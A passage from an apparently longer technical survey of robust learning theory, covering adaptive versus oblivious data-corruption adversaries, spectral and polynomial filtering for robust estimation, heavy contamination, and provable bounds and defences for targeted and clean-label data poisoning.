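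*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) considers the problem of deciding between two fully specified distributions on a finite set. It proves that for Huber contamination, deletion and total variation corruption, an adaptive adversary with rate $\eta$ is no stronger than an oblivious one with a slightly higher rate, such as $1.01\eta$, if the tester may use a constant factor more data. The paper also shows that the small increase in the rate can matter, because for some pairs of distributions a tiny change in $\eta$ raises the required sample size by a polynomial factor.

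### A class that only an adaptive adversary makes unlearnable

The third gap is infinite. Ben-David and colleagues showed that any class of distributions learnable from clean data remains learnable when an oblivious adversary adds false points, but they left open whether this also holds for an adaptive adversary. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* shows that a class learnable from clean data is not always learnable when the adversary is adaptive.

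The counterexample uses the kind of class that Ben-David and colleagues had used for deletion, in which a rare value identifies each distribution. Here, most draws give one fixed, uninformative value, some give a random member of a finite set of numbers, and a few give a marker that identifies the set.

Suppose the true set is either a large one with a trillion numbers or a small one with a billion of them, and the sample contains 1,000 numbers from it. These are almost certainly all different in both cases. The adaptive adversary can't delete the true markers, but it can add false ones:

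- If the large set is the true one, it adds markers for a small set that happens to contain all 1,000 numbers in the sample.
- If a small set is the true one, it adds markers for the large set.

In both cases, the learner sees markers for two sets and 1,000 different numbers that belong to both, so it can't tell which set is the true one. The adversary needs only a small budget because markers are much rarer than members of the set, but choosing the wrong set causes a much larger error.

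An oblivious adversary can't do this because it must choose the small set before the sample is drawn. If the large set is the true one, 999 of every 1,000 numbers drawn from it fall outside any given small set, so the sample exposes the false markers.

This does not contradict the subsampling theorem, which converts any algorithm that works against the oblivious adversary into one that works against the adaptive one. As *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* explains, the theorem's sample size depends on the size of the domain. An adversary who adds points can turn a blank into any possible example, so if there are infinitely many possible examples, $d$ is infinite and the theorem gives no finite sample size.

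Limiting the domain to a finite set of values makes the theorem apply again, but the required sample size grows with the size of the domain. The class in the counterexample contains arbitrarily large sets, so for any sample size, some of them defeat the learner. Blanc and Valiant also prove that subsampling against the usual adversaries who can replace examples requires $m$ to be at least of order $n\ln d$, up to logarithmic factors in $n$.

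For deletion, by contrast, $d$ is 2 even on an infinite domain, so the theorem rules out a similar counterexample. The class above is not a counterexample for deletion, because even an oblivious adversary can make it unlearnable by deleting the markers.

Data on a computer have a finite domain. To apply the theorem to real-valued data, Blanc and Valiant round each coordinate to the precision the algorithm uses, so $\ln d$ is proportional to the number of bits in an example. For an image of 10,000 pixels with 8 bits each, $\ln d$ is about 55,000. The infinite gap can't occur for such data, but the theorem's sample size is very large.

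### Keeping the dataset secret

If seeing the sample helps an attacker, a developer might protect a model by keeping its training data secret. Canonne and colleagues call this a potential, partial defence against poisoning. Blanc and Valiant conclude from their theorem that private data are not much more robust than public data. These assessments are compatible because Blanc and Valiant ignore polynomial factors in the amount of data, whereas Canonne and colleagues measure them. Such a factor may matter a great deal to a developer with a fixed dataset, for example if a method needs 100 million examples rather than one million.

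However, the saving seems to require a great deal of computation. The tester that needs only a million points uses a very slow procedure to find suspicious points. Canonne and colleagues give evidence that every efficient tester needs about as many points against an oblivious adversary as against an adaptive one, and they provide a fast algorithm that needs only this many against either. For mean testing, then, hiding the sample from the adversary probably doesn't reduce the data a practical method needs.

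An attacker who can't see the sample still knows everything an oblivious adversary knows, including the population and the learning algorithm. In the running example, an attacker who has never seen the 1,000 examples can work out which kind of B example to mislabel, and needs about five more flips to be fairly sure of success. Hiding the data doesn't lower the $2\eta$ error floor either.

Blanc and Valiant recommend that practitioners try subsampling even when they are unsure which adversary they face. The theorem requires the adversary to edit the sample without knowing which examples the learner will pick, though the data need not be secret. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 examples and trains on 1,000 of them, and an attacker can corrupt 5% of the full set. If the developer picks the 1,000 at random after the attacker has finished, about 50 of them are corrupted. If the attacker can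 predict the selection, it can replace all 1,000 with its 5,000 edits.

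## Learning from a corrupted sample by filtering

Random subsampling limits how much an adversary gains by seeing the sample, but a share $\eta$ of the remaining data is still corrupted, so the learner needs an algorithm that tolerates corruption. The main efficient approach is the filter, which repeatedly finds a statistic whose value should not occur in clean data and removes the points responsible. The filter is easiest to understand for mean estimation.

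### The mean in one dimension

One extreme value can badly distort an average but barely moves the median, as in the example of the misreading instrument. The trimmed mean is also robust. The version in the University of Washington notes discards the highest share $2\eta$ and the lowest share $2\eta$ of the points and averages the rest. Since at most a share $\eta$ is corrupted, trimming removes at least a share $\eta$ of honest points from each end. If the honest data have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$, Chebyshev's inequality puts all but a share $\eta$ of them within $\sigma/\sqrt\eta$ of the mean. Roughly speaking, every remaining point, corrupted or not, lies within that distance. When $\eta$ is 1%, the distance is $10\sigma$, so the remaining corrupted points can move the average by about $0.1\sigma$. Losing honest points has an effect of similar size, and the total error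 is of order $\sigma\sqrt\eta$.

A general fact lies behind this rate. If two distributions have variance at most $\sigma^2$ and are within total variation distance $\eta$, their means differ by at most order $\sigma\sqrt\eta$. Bahng and Zhang call this the fundamental lemma of robust mean estimation. To prove it, couple $Y$ and $Z$ so that they differ with probability at most $\eta$, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between their means. Only draws on which they differ contribute to $\Delta$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

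$$\Delta^2 = \big(\mathbb E[(Y-Z)\,\mathbf 1\{Y\neq Z\}]\big)^2 \le \eta\;\mathbb E[(Y-Z)^2].$$

The last expectation is the variance of $Y-Z$, which is at most $4\sigma^2$, plus $\Delta^2$. Solving for $\Delta$ gives

$$|\Delta| \le 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}}.$$

At 1%, this is $0.201\sigma$. The bound is exact, with equality when $Y$ is 0 in 99% of cases and about $10\sigma$ otherwise, and $Z = -Y$.

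The lemma leads to an estimator that works without identifying which points the adversary changed. It searches for any list of $n$ points that agrees with the received sample in at least $(1-\eta)n$ places and has variance at most $\sigma^2$, then returns that list's mean. Apart from sampling error, the clean sample is one such list. Any other differs from it in at most $2\eta n$ places, so their means are close.

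### Outliers at ordinary distances

The lemma applies to each direction separately, so this estimator has the same error in any number of dimensions. But the search takes exponential time, and the obvious shortcuts fail.

A standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions has variance 1 in every direction, and its draws lie at a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from the mean. With $d=10{,}000$, that distance is 100. Suppose an adversary moves 1% of the sample to the point that is 1 above the mean in every coordinate. This point is also at distance 100, and each of its coordinates is only one standard deviation above the mean, so neither its distance nor any single coordinate is unusual. Yet the sample average moves by 0.01 in each of the 10,000 coordinates, a total distance of 1. In general, an adversary who corrupts a fraction $\eta$ of the sample can move the average by $\eta\sqrt d$ in this way.

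Taking the median of each coordinate doesn't help. In this example, each median moves by about 0.0127, for a total of 1.27, which is slightly worse than the average. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can have an error of the same order. The Tukey median, the point that is most central when viewed from every direction at once, has an error of order $\eta$ in any dimension, but computing it is NP-hard. According to Kamath, before 2016 every known method either took time exponential in the dimension or had an error that grew polynomially with the dimension.

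### The spectral filter

The algorithms that resolved this dilemma don't try to find every corrupted point. Corrupted points in random directions largely cancel out. To move the mean far, they have to lie in roughly the same direction, and this raises the variance in that direction. If a share $\eta$ of the points moves the mean by $\delta$, those points are on average $\delta/\eta$ out, so they add at least about

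$$\eta\left(\frac{\delta}{\eta}\right)^2=\frac{\delta^2}{\eta}$$

to the variance. In the example, this is $1^2/0.01=100$, while the honest variance is 1. The covariance matrix contains the variance in every direction, and its top eigenvector, which is fast to compute, is the direction in which the variance is largest.

The version of the spectral filter that Diakonikolas and Kane describe for general use repeats these steps:

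1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the current points, and find the direction $v$ with the largest variance.
2. If that variance is at most slightly larger than clean data would have, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along $v$. Keep the scores of the share $\eta$ of points that score highest and set all other scores to zero.
4. Remove each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and return to step 1.

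In the example, $v$ is the diagonal direction. Along $v$, the corrupted points lie 99 above the sample mean, and most honest points lie within 3 or 4 of the mean. The corrupted points all have the same score, about 9,800, and make up the top 1% of scores, so step 4 removes all of them in one round.

A more careful adversary spreads its points among the honest ones, and the filter then removes some of both. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that whenever the variance is clearly too large, corrupted points account for at least half of the total score. Each round therefore removes, on average, at least as many corrupted points as honest ones. Since there are only $\eta n$ corrupted points, the filter removes at most a small multiple of $\eta n$ honest points in total, with probability at least 2/3. Each round always removes the point with the highest score, so the process must end.

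The proof requires the clean sample to be stable, which means that deleting any small share of it barely changes its mean or variance in any direction. Stability also justifies the filter's stopping rule. Suppose that deleting a share $\eta$ of the clean sample moves its mean by at most $\delta$ and its variance by at most $\delta^2/\eta$. If the filter stops when the largest variance is at most $1+\lambda$, the final error is of order $\delta+\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, even if some corrupted points remain in the data.

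Diakonikolas and Kane report that randomised filters typically finish after a few rounds on real datasets with planted outliers. Bahng and Zhang describe a related defence for neural networks, called spectral signatures, which looks for unusual directions in the network's internal representation of its training examples. This defence fails if the poisoned examples distort the representation, because they may then no longer stand out.

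### Rates for Gaussian and other data

The achievable error depends on the clean distribution. The table omits constants, and its last three rows assume a variance of 1 in every direction.

| Clean distribution | Lowest possible error | Efficient algorithms under strong contamination | Efficient rate at $\eta=1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation at most $\sigma$ in every direction | $\sigma\sqrt\eta$ | $\sigma\sqrt\eta$ | $0.1\sigma$ |
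| Bounded fourth moments | $\eta^{3/4}$ | $\eta^{3/4}$ | 0.032 |
| Tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | $\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}$ | $\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}$ | 0.021 |
| Gaussian | $\eta$ | $\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}$ | 0.021 |

None of these errors grows with the dimension, but the number of examples needed to reach them does. The error in the first row requires about $d/\eta$ examples, and the errors in the last two rows require about $d/\eta^2$. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, these come to 1 million and 100 million examples.

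Sources disagree about the error an efficient algorithm can achieve in the Gaussian case. Bahng and Zhang state that it is of order $\eta$ under strong contamination. Diakonikolas and Kane give that rate only for additive contamination, where the adversary can't remove honest points. For strong contamination, they and Kamath give $\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}$. The disagreement may arise because Bahng and Zhang treat "strong contamination" and "Huber contamination" as the same model. The order-$\eta$ rate holds for Huber's additive model when the covariance is known, but no known efficient algorithm achieves it under strong contamination.

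A calculation in one direction shows why removing points matters. Suppose honest data have mean $\delta$ and variance 1 along $v$, and a Huber adversary wants the corrupted data to have mean 0 and variance 1. The added points must then have mean $-(1-\eta)\delta/\eta$. For the overall variance to be 1, their mean square must be

$$1-\frac{(1-\eta)\delta^2}{\eta}\le 1.$$

A squared mean can't exceed the mean square, so $\delta\le\eta/(1-\eta)$. With $\eta$ at 1%, any shift larger than about 0.0101 changes the variance.

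An adversary who can also remove points can cause a much larger error. It can move the highest 1% of the honest values to 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. This shifts the average by about 0.053 but leaves the variance within half a percent of 1, so the spectral filter stops at once and returns the shifted mean. The median along $v$ would be off by only 0.025, but the learner doesn't know $v$ and can no longer find it from the variance.

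This attack makes the data lopsided, which would show up in the third moments, but there are about 170 billion of them in 10,000 dimensions. The adversary can also match the third moments, and then still higher ones, by accepting a smaller shift. Each further order multiplies the number of moments to check.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, used this idea to prove a lower bound. They hide a non-Gaussian distribution in one unknown direction, match its low-order moments to a Gaussian's, and make all other directions exactly Gaussian. Any statistical query algorithm that achieves error of order $\eta$ then needs time at least $d^{\Omega(\log^{1/4}(1/\eta))}$, which exceeds every polynomial in $d$ and $1/\eta$. They also give an algorithm that achieves this error in time of order $d^{O(\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)})}$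 for fixed $\eta$. The lower bound doesn't apply to Huber contamination, where a polynomial-time algorithm achieves error of order $\eta$. The problem is therefore computationally harder when the adversary can replace points than when it can only add them, at least for statistical query algorithms.

*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that the lower bound is for total variation corruption, so it carries over to strong contamination. The bound is evidence, not proof, that the loss is unavoidable, because it rules out only one family of algorithms. Other researchers have proved similar bounds on the underlying hidden-direction problem for sum-of-squares algorithms and low-degree polynomial tests. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, added tests that compare any low-degree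 polynomial of the data with a threshold. The earlier bounds suggest that efficient tests need about $d^{m/2}$ examples when the hidden distribution matches $m$ moments. The 2025 paper also gives a reason for caution about this estimate, because for some such distributions a threshold test of degree about $\log d$ needs only about $d^{m/4}$.

In any case, the loss is modest. The factor $\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}$ is 2.1 at a contamination rate of 1% and 3.0 at 0.01%.

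Robustness can require a larger increase in sample size when the mean has only $k$ non-zero coordinates out of $d$. Without corruption, about $k\log d$ examples are enough, while the known efficient robust algorithms need about $k^2\log d$. For $k=30$ and $d=10{,}000$, these are roughly 280 and 8,300 examples, ignoring constants. The 2016 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid a nearly quadratic gap, even under Huber contamination.

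### Polynomial regression and one distant point

Robust mean estimation can also help train models. Many methods reduce an average loss by following its gradient. The gradient is an average over examples, so a learner can replace it with a robust estimate. But the share of misclassified examples is not a smooth loss, so this approach does not directly apply to it. ERM reaches the $2\eta$ floor for classification, though it can take exponential time.

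Polynomial regression is a standard efficient alternative when the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs. With labels $y = \pm 1$, it finds the low-degree polynomial $p$ that minimizes the average of $|y-p(x)|$. It then predicts $+1$ wherever $p(x)$ exceeds the cut-off that fits the labels best. The fraction of examples it misclassifies is at most half the average of $|y-p(x)|$.

This method tolerates false labels. Suppose some polynomial $p^*$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rule on average. Flipping a label changes the error $|y-p^*(x)|$ by at most 2, so flipping a share $\eta$ of the labels raises the average error to at most $2\eta+\varepsilon$. The fitted polynomial's average error on the corrupted sample is no larger, so the classifier disagrees with at most a share $\eta+\varepsilon/2$ of the labels in that sample and is wrong on at most about $2\eta+\varepsilon/2$ of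 the true labels.

A single false input can have unlimited influence on a polynomial fit, because polynomials grow without bound. Suppose the label is the sign of a single number $x$, and the learner fits a line to 1,000 clean examples with $x$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. An adversary adds one example at $x=1{,}000{,}000$ with the label $-1$. Changing the slope by a small amount $s$ changes the loss at this point by $1{,}000{,}000\,s$, but changes the total loss at the clean points by at most about $800\,s$. The best line therefore passes almost exactly through the false point. This line is nearly flat over the clean data, and the classifier is wrong about half the time.

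In this example, the learner could discard any implausibly large $x$. In high dimensions, the difficulty is the same as for the mean, because a point at an ordinary distance from the centre can still give a polynomial a very large value. With 10,000 dimensions, the polynomial $(x_1+\dots+x_d)/\sqrt d$ is usually about 1 in size on Gaussian data, but it equals 100 at the point whose coordinates are all 1, which is at an ordinary distance from the centre.

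### Iterative polynomial filtering

Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, repair polynomial regression by first filtering the training inputs. They call strong contamination "bounded contamination". Their algorithm resembles Iterative Chow Filtering, but it removes training points instead of test points and compares them with a reference sample of clean, unlabelled inputs. It searches for a low-degree polynomial that is tiny on average over the reference sample but has a large total over the training points. It then removes the training points where that polynomial is largest in absolute value, and repeats until no such polynomial is left. The search is a convex optimization problem, so it is efficient when the degree is low.

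As before, a parameter $R$ controls how conservatively the filter removes points. Up to a small error term, at most a $1/R$ fraction of all the points it removes are uncorrupted.

The filter protects regression by controlling the polynomial $p^*(x)^2-1$, which is close to zero on average over clean inputs because $p^*$ is close to $+1$ or $-1$ there. The learner doesn't know $p^*$, but the filter covers every polynomial whose average on clean inputs is close to zero. After filtering, the average of $p^*(x)^2$ over the surviving corrupted points can't be much above 1 unless very few of them survive. When it isn't, $|p^*(x)|$ is about 1 or less on average over these points, so each adds at most about 2 on average to the total absolute error, which is about what a flipped label adds.

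Suppose an adversary has replaced 100 of 10,000 examples, and the filter, with $R=2$, removes 60 of the replacements. It then removes at most about 60 honest examples. The 40 remaining replacements can cause at most about 40 errors on the filtered data. Even if the classifier is wrong on the 60 honest examples removed and on the 100 originals that the adversary replaced, it misclassifies at most 200 of the original 10,000 examples. This error rate is $2\eta$, the lowest that any deterministic learner can guarantee in general. The algorithm doesn't need $\eta$ as an input.

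Filtering has moved back and forth between research on corruption and research on shift. An early version removed outliers when learning halfspaces from data with malicious noise, and the robust mean estimators of 2016 refined it. Researchers on distribution shift then adapted it, using squares of polynomials, to find test inputs that differ from the training data. Klivans and colleagues brought this version back to corrupted training data and extended it to polynomials that can be negative, such as the $p^*(x)^2-1$ they needed to handle. Iterative Chow Filtering followed in 2026.

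### Running times

Before this work, researchers widely believed that approximating a rule by polynomials was enough to handle false labels but not false inputs. Klivans and colleagues show that it is enough for both. Their table gives running times for an excess error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, where $d$ is the number of features:

| Rules to learn | Clean inputs | False labels only, or bounded contamination | Heavy contamination, half the data added |
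|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of $k$ halfspaces | Gaussian | $d^{O(\log k)}$ | $d^{O(k^6)}$ |
| Boolean circuits of depth $t$ and size $d$ | Uniform bits | $d^{O(\log d)^{t-1}}$ | $d^{O(\log d)^{O(t)}}$ |
| Thresholds of degree-$k$ polynomials | Gaussian | $d^{O(k^2)}$ | $d^{O_k(1)}$ |
| Monotone functions | Uniform bits | $2^{\tilde O(\sqrt d)}$ | At least $2^{\Omega(d)}$ |

The notation $O_k(1)$ means the exponent depends only on $k$. False labels and bounded contamination share a column because their running times are the same in every row. For intersections of halfspaces under bounded contamination, the best earlier algorithm whose error was a constant multiple of $\eta$ had an exponent of order $k^6$ and an error of $4\eta$ instead of $2\eta$.

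These results are theoretical. For intersections of halfspaces, the exponent also contains a factor of $1/\varepsilon^8$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ for false labels alone. At an excess error of 0.1, this factor is 100 million, so nobody could run the algorithm with the parameters from the proof. The method also requires a known, well-behaved input distribution, such as a Gaussian or uniform bits. Some such assumption seems necessary, because strong evidence indicates that learning even halfspaces from noisy data is computationally hard when the input distribution is arbitrary.

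The filter can also test this assumption. In tolerant testable learning, the learner rejects the training set if the share of points the filter removes exceeds a threshold slightly above $\tau$. If the learner accepts, its classifier's error on the distribution that produced the training set is within $\tau+\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. The learner must accept whenever the training inputs are within total variation distance $\tau$ of the assumed distribution. A laboratory that can't verify how its instrument behaves can use this test to check the data it has. The method requires sandwiching polynomials, which are pairs that bound a rule from above and below.

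### Heavy contamination

Learning under bounded contamination is impossible once half of the sample may be false. Klivans and colleagues also study heavy contamination, in which most of the training set may come from the adversary. The learner starts with $m$ clean examples. After seeing them, the adversary can add any examples it likes, bringing the total to at most $Km$, but it can't remove clean ones. With $K=5$, the adversary can supply up to 80% of the training set.

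No fixed error guarantee is possible here. With $K=2$, the adversary can add a copy of the population with every label reversed, and the learner can't tell which half is clean. The guarantee therefore depends on how well some hypothesis fits the whole training set. Let $\text{opt}_{\text{total}}$ be the lowest share of errors that any hypothesis in the class makes on all the examples, clean and added. The learner's error on the clean distribution is at most

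$$K\cdot\text{opt}_{\text{total}}+\varepsilon.$$

The factor $K$ is there because all of these errors could fall on clean examples. If the best hypothesis makes 10 errors on 1,000 examples, of which 200 are clean, it could be wrong on 5% of the clean ones. In the reversed-labels example, $\text{opt}_{\text{total}}$ is 50% for any class, so the bound is 100%, which is not useful. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for any class containing some rule and its opposite, no learner can guarantee an error rate below half of $K\cdot\text{opt}_{\text{total}}$, even if the clean labels are perfect.

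The algorithm again filters the inputs and then runs polynomial regression, with two changes. First, the filter removes points less readily, with $R=2K/\varepsilon$, because otherwise clean points could make up too much of what it removes from such a large set. Second, the rules must have sandwiching polynomials, which bound each rule at every input. The filter keeps the gap between these polynomials small on the surviving data. An ordinary approximation is only accurate on average over clean inputs and may be wrong at every false one, which is tolerable when false inputs are few but not when they outnumber the clean ones.

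Monotone functions show that ordinary approximation isn't enough. A function of $d$ bits is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 never changes its output from $+1$ to $-1$. Suppose the true rule is constant, either always $+1$ or always $-1$. Both rules are monotone. The adversary doubles the dataset by adding random inputs with the opposite label. Half of the labels are now $+1$ and half are $-1$ whichever rule is true, so the learner can only guess which one it is.

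Yet some monotone function almost certainly fits the whole dataset. Monotonicity restricts the labels of two inputs only if they are comparable, meaning that one has a 1 wherever the other does. Two random strings of 100 bits are comparable with probability less than one in a trillion. Even among 200,000 such strings, half of them clean, the chance that at least one pair is comparable is only about 1.3%. Without comparable pairs, every labelling is consistent with some monotone function, so $\text{opt}_{\text{total}}$ is zero. A successful learner would then need an error of at most $\varepsilon$, which is impossible here. In general, the number of clean examples needed grows exponentially with $d$.

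Under bounded contamination, the target is instead $2\eta+\varepsilon$, which allows for the corrupted share. If 10% of the labels are false, the learner can still identify the true constant rule from the majority label. If half are false, the target exceeds 1, so any error rate meets it. Under heavy contamination, the adversary has an advantage because it can add many false examples without raising the learner's permitted error.

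### The running example as heavy contamination

The density-ratio decomposition splits the 1,000 training examples into, on average, 200 draws from the half-and-half test population and 800 surplus examples from group A, which is heavy contamination with $K=5$. All the labels are correct, so if the class contains the true rule, that rule fits every example and $\text{opt}_{\text{total}}$ is zero. The bound is then $\varepsilon$, although 80% of the data counts as contamination. The general guarantee for strong contamination allowed an excess error of 80% for the same shift.

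If an adversary also adds seven mislabelled examples, the main term rises to at most $7/200$, or 3.5%. If the class contains only the uneven and even hypotheses, the uneven one fits the training set best, with 48 errors, so the main term is $48/200=24\%$. This equals the earlier density-ratio bound. The uneven hypothesis's true test error is 16%.

The filtering algorithm wouldn't have this guarantee with only 200 clean examples. Its proof requires a number of examples that includes a factor of $K^2/\varepsilon^5$, which is 2.5 million at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $K=5$, before accounting for the number of features. The algorithm also needs unlabelled inputs from the test population, which a learner facing a shift may have. ERM satisfies the same kind of bound when the class is simple enough for the clean sample, so the filter's main advantage is shorter computing time.

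Klivans and colleagues leave open what efficient learners can achieve when an adversary must correctly label every example it adds. Their lower bound for monotone functions doesn't cover this case because it relies on false labels. The difficulty remains even with correct labels because many efficient algorithms depend on the distribution of the inputs, and an adversary can distort that distribution without mislabelling anything.

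## Correctly labelled poison and attacks on a single prediction

The guarantees so far bound the average error over the whole test population, but an attacker may care about only one prediction. For example, a loan applicant may want a bank's model to approve one application, or a company may want a recommendation system to favour one product. In instance-targeted poisoning, the adversary knows the test input $x$ before it edits the training set, and it tries to make the trained model misclassify $x$. The learner doesn't know which input is the target, and the adversary may make different edits for each target.

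Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, measure the damage by the share of test examples that the adversary could have attacked successfully:

$$\Pr_{S\sim D^n,\,(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{some } S'\in B_\eta(S) \text{ gives } h_{S'}(x)\neq y\big].$$

Here $B_\eta(S)$ contains every training set that differs from $S$ in at most $\eta n$ examples, and $h_{S'}$ is the model trained on $S'$. We call this quantity the targeted error.

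The targeted error can be far higher than the average error. Suppose the population consists of 20 equally common groups, the input reveals only the group, and each group has its own label. A sample of 1,000 contains about 50 examples per group. With $\eta$ at 5%, an adversary can make 50 edits. An untargeted adversary can use them to outnumber the correct labels in one group or produce near-ties in two, so the average error is at most about 10%. A targeted adversary needs to flip only about 26 labels in the target's group. It can do this for any target, so the targeted error is 100%.

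### VC dimension and the optimal error

The attack works because the class can label each of the 20 groups independently. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$ measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of points that the class can shatter, meaning label in every possible way.

Rules of the form "a papaya is good if its softness exceeds $t$" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule labels a firm papaya good and a softer one bad. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. They can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair. The class of all rules for 20 groups has VC dimension 20.

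Hanneke and colleagues prove that when the class contains the true rule, the lowest targeted error a learner can guarantee is proportional to $\eta d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. The lower bound on average error was $2\eta$, regardless of $d$.

The proof of the lower bound uses $d$ points that the class shatters. One is very common, and each of the others has probability $\eta/2$. Coin tosses decide the true labels. A rare point appears $\eta n/2$ times on average, so by Markov's inequality it appears at most $\eta n$ times in at least half of all samples. In those samples, the adversary can relabel every copy of the point, and the learner can only guess its label. The rare points have a total probability of $(d-1)\eta/2$, so the targeted error grows with $d$.

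The exact constant is unknown. The lower bound is $\eta d/32$, capped at 1%, and the upper bound is $42\eta d$. With $\eta=0.1\%$ and $d=10$, the bounds are 0.03% and 42%.

### Voting over disjoint parts of the data

The upper bound comes from splitting the training set into disjoint parts, training one model on each, and taking a majority vote. Each poisoned example affects only the model trained on its part.

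Suppose 101 models vote on an input, and 61 call it good and 40 bad, a lead of 21. Each model that the adversary turns reduces the lead by two. After 10 poisoned examples, the vote is at worst 51 to 50 and the prediction stands. An eleventh could reverse it. The learner can therefore attach a certificate to this prediction, stating that no 10 edits could have changed it. (The formula that Hanneke and colleagues print is slightly more cautious and guarantees 9.)

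This count assumes that a replaced example stays in the same part. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, an earlier method of this type, assigns examples to parts with a hash function. Replacing an example can then affect both the part that loses the old example and the part that gains the new one. A lead of 21 is still safe against 10 additions, but only 5 such replacements.

More parts make the vote harder to overturn, but each model gets less data. Hanneke and colleagues use about $7\eta n$ parts of $1/(7\eta)$ examples each. With 100,000 examples and $\eta=0.1\%$, that is 700 models trained on about 143 examples each, and the adversary can alter the training data of at most 100 of them. For the vote to be wrong, at least 350 models must be wrong, so at least 250 must have been wrong without an attack. If the models err on 2% of inputs on average without an attack, Markov's inequality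 implies that at least 250 of them err on at most 5.6% of inputs.

The general proof uses rounder fractions and bounds the targeted error by six times the error of a single model. A known learning algorithm has an expected error of at most $d/(k+1)$ on $k$ honest examples, which here is at most $7\eta d$. The targeted error is therefore at most $42\eta d$.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, had already used voting to show that every learnable class remains learnable, with certificates, if the number of edits grows more slowly than the sample size $n$, for example as $\sqrt n$. If the adversary also doesn't know the learner's random choices, training one model on a small random subset is enough for learnability, but it doesn't provide certificates. With a million examples, 100 of them poisoned, a random subset of 100 has at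 most a 1% chance of containing any poison.

Gao and colleagues prove that, for some learning problems, an adversary who controls a fixed share of the sample, however small, can attack nearly every test point, given enough data. In their example, the inputs lie on two parallel circles, one above the origin with positive labels and one below it with negative labels, and the hypotheses are planes through the origin. To attack a point on the upper circle, the adversary flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted plane then fits the edited data perfectly. A learner that becomes arbitrarily accurate on honest data must also learn this plane, because the edited data look like honest data for which the tilted plane is the true rule.

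The upper bound of Hanneke and colleagues still applies here. Planes through the origin in three dimensions have VC dimension 3, so voting keeps the targeted error below $126\eta$, or 12.6% when $\eta$ is 0.1%. The two results are compatible because the voting learner does not become arbitrarily accurate. For a fixed $\eta$, each of its models is trained on about $1/(7\eta)$ examples, however large the full sample is. Resisting the attack therefore requires giving up some accuracy on honest data.

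If no hypothesis is perfect, Hanneke and colleagues bound the targeted error by a constant times the best hypothesis's error plus a constant times $\eta d$. For deterministic learners, the first constant must be at least 2. To see why, suppose there is only one input and its label is a fair coin toss, so every hypothesis has an error of 50%. If the learner predicts the majority label among 10,000 examples, the majority's lead is typically around 100, and an adversary who can flip 100 labels can reverse any lead below 200. The adversary knows the target's label, so it can force a mistake about 98% of the time, nearly twice the best hypothesis's error.

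A learner that answered by tossing a coin would be wrong only half the time in this example, so randomness can help. Hanneke and colleagues left open what role randomness plays in general, and *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) takes up that question.

### Correctly labelled poison

An attacker may be unable to falsify labels, for example because the developer's own staff assign them. In a clean-label attack, the attacker can only add correctly labelled examples. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who may add any number of such examples after seeing the training set and the target.

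The poisoned data resemble data under covariate shift. If the hypothesis class contains the true rule, the attack raises ERM's average error only slightly, because ERM still fits the whole original sample.

Individual predictions can still be vulnerable. Suppose the inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, every true label is negative, and each hypothesis labels one interval, possibly empty, as positive. One version of ERM picks the longest interval that contains no training example. With 1,000 examples, this interval usually covers less than 1% of the inputs, so the error is below 1%. For any target outside the training set, the adversary can add correctly labelled examples to all the other gaps until the target's gap is the longest. The poisoned model then misclassifies the target, although its error is still below 1%.

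A version of ERM that picks the shortest interval containing all the positive examples resists the attack. Similarly, if the true rule for papayas is a rectangle in the colour-softness plane, the learner can pick the smallest rectangle containing all the tasty papayas in the sample. Adding a tasty papaya may enlarge this rectangle, but never beyond the true one, and adding a bad papaya changes nothing. The attack can therefore correct mistakes but not create them. Blum and colleagues prove this for all intersection-closed classes, in which the overlap of any two hypotheses' positive regions is also the positive region of a hypothesis. For rectangles, which have VC dimension 4, their bound requires about 3,500 examples to keep the attackable share below 5% with 99% confidence.

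For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, no learner can make the attackable share small for every distribution. In three dimensions, Blum and colleagues use the surface of a ball:

1. A plane cuts the surface in a circle. The true rule labels the circle and the cap beyond it positive, and everything else negative.
2. All honest examples lie on the circle, so all their labels are positive.
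3. To attack a point $x_0$ on the circle, the adversary takes a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at $x_0$. It adds as many random points from this circle as there are honest examples. These points lie outside the positive cap, so their correct labels are negative.

The learner now sees one circle of positive points and one of negative points. The positive circle may be the honest one, in which case $x_0$ is positive. The data would look the same if the negative circle were honest, its cap were negative and everything else were positive, and then $x_0$ would be negative. Any learner is wrong about $x_0$ half the time, and more data doesn't help because the adversary can add equally many points.

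The construction needs honest data on the boundary of the true rule. Learning becomes possible again if the data have a margin, that is, if no honest input lies within some distance $\gamma/2$ of the boundary. The learner can then divide the space into cells so small that no cell with honest data crosses the boundary. It labels each cell from the training examples in it, and correctly labelled additions can't mislead it.

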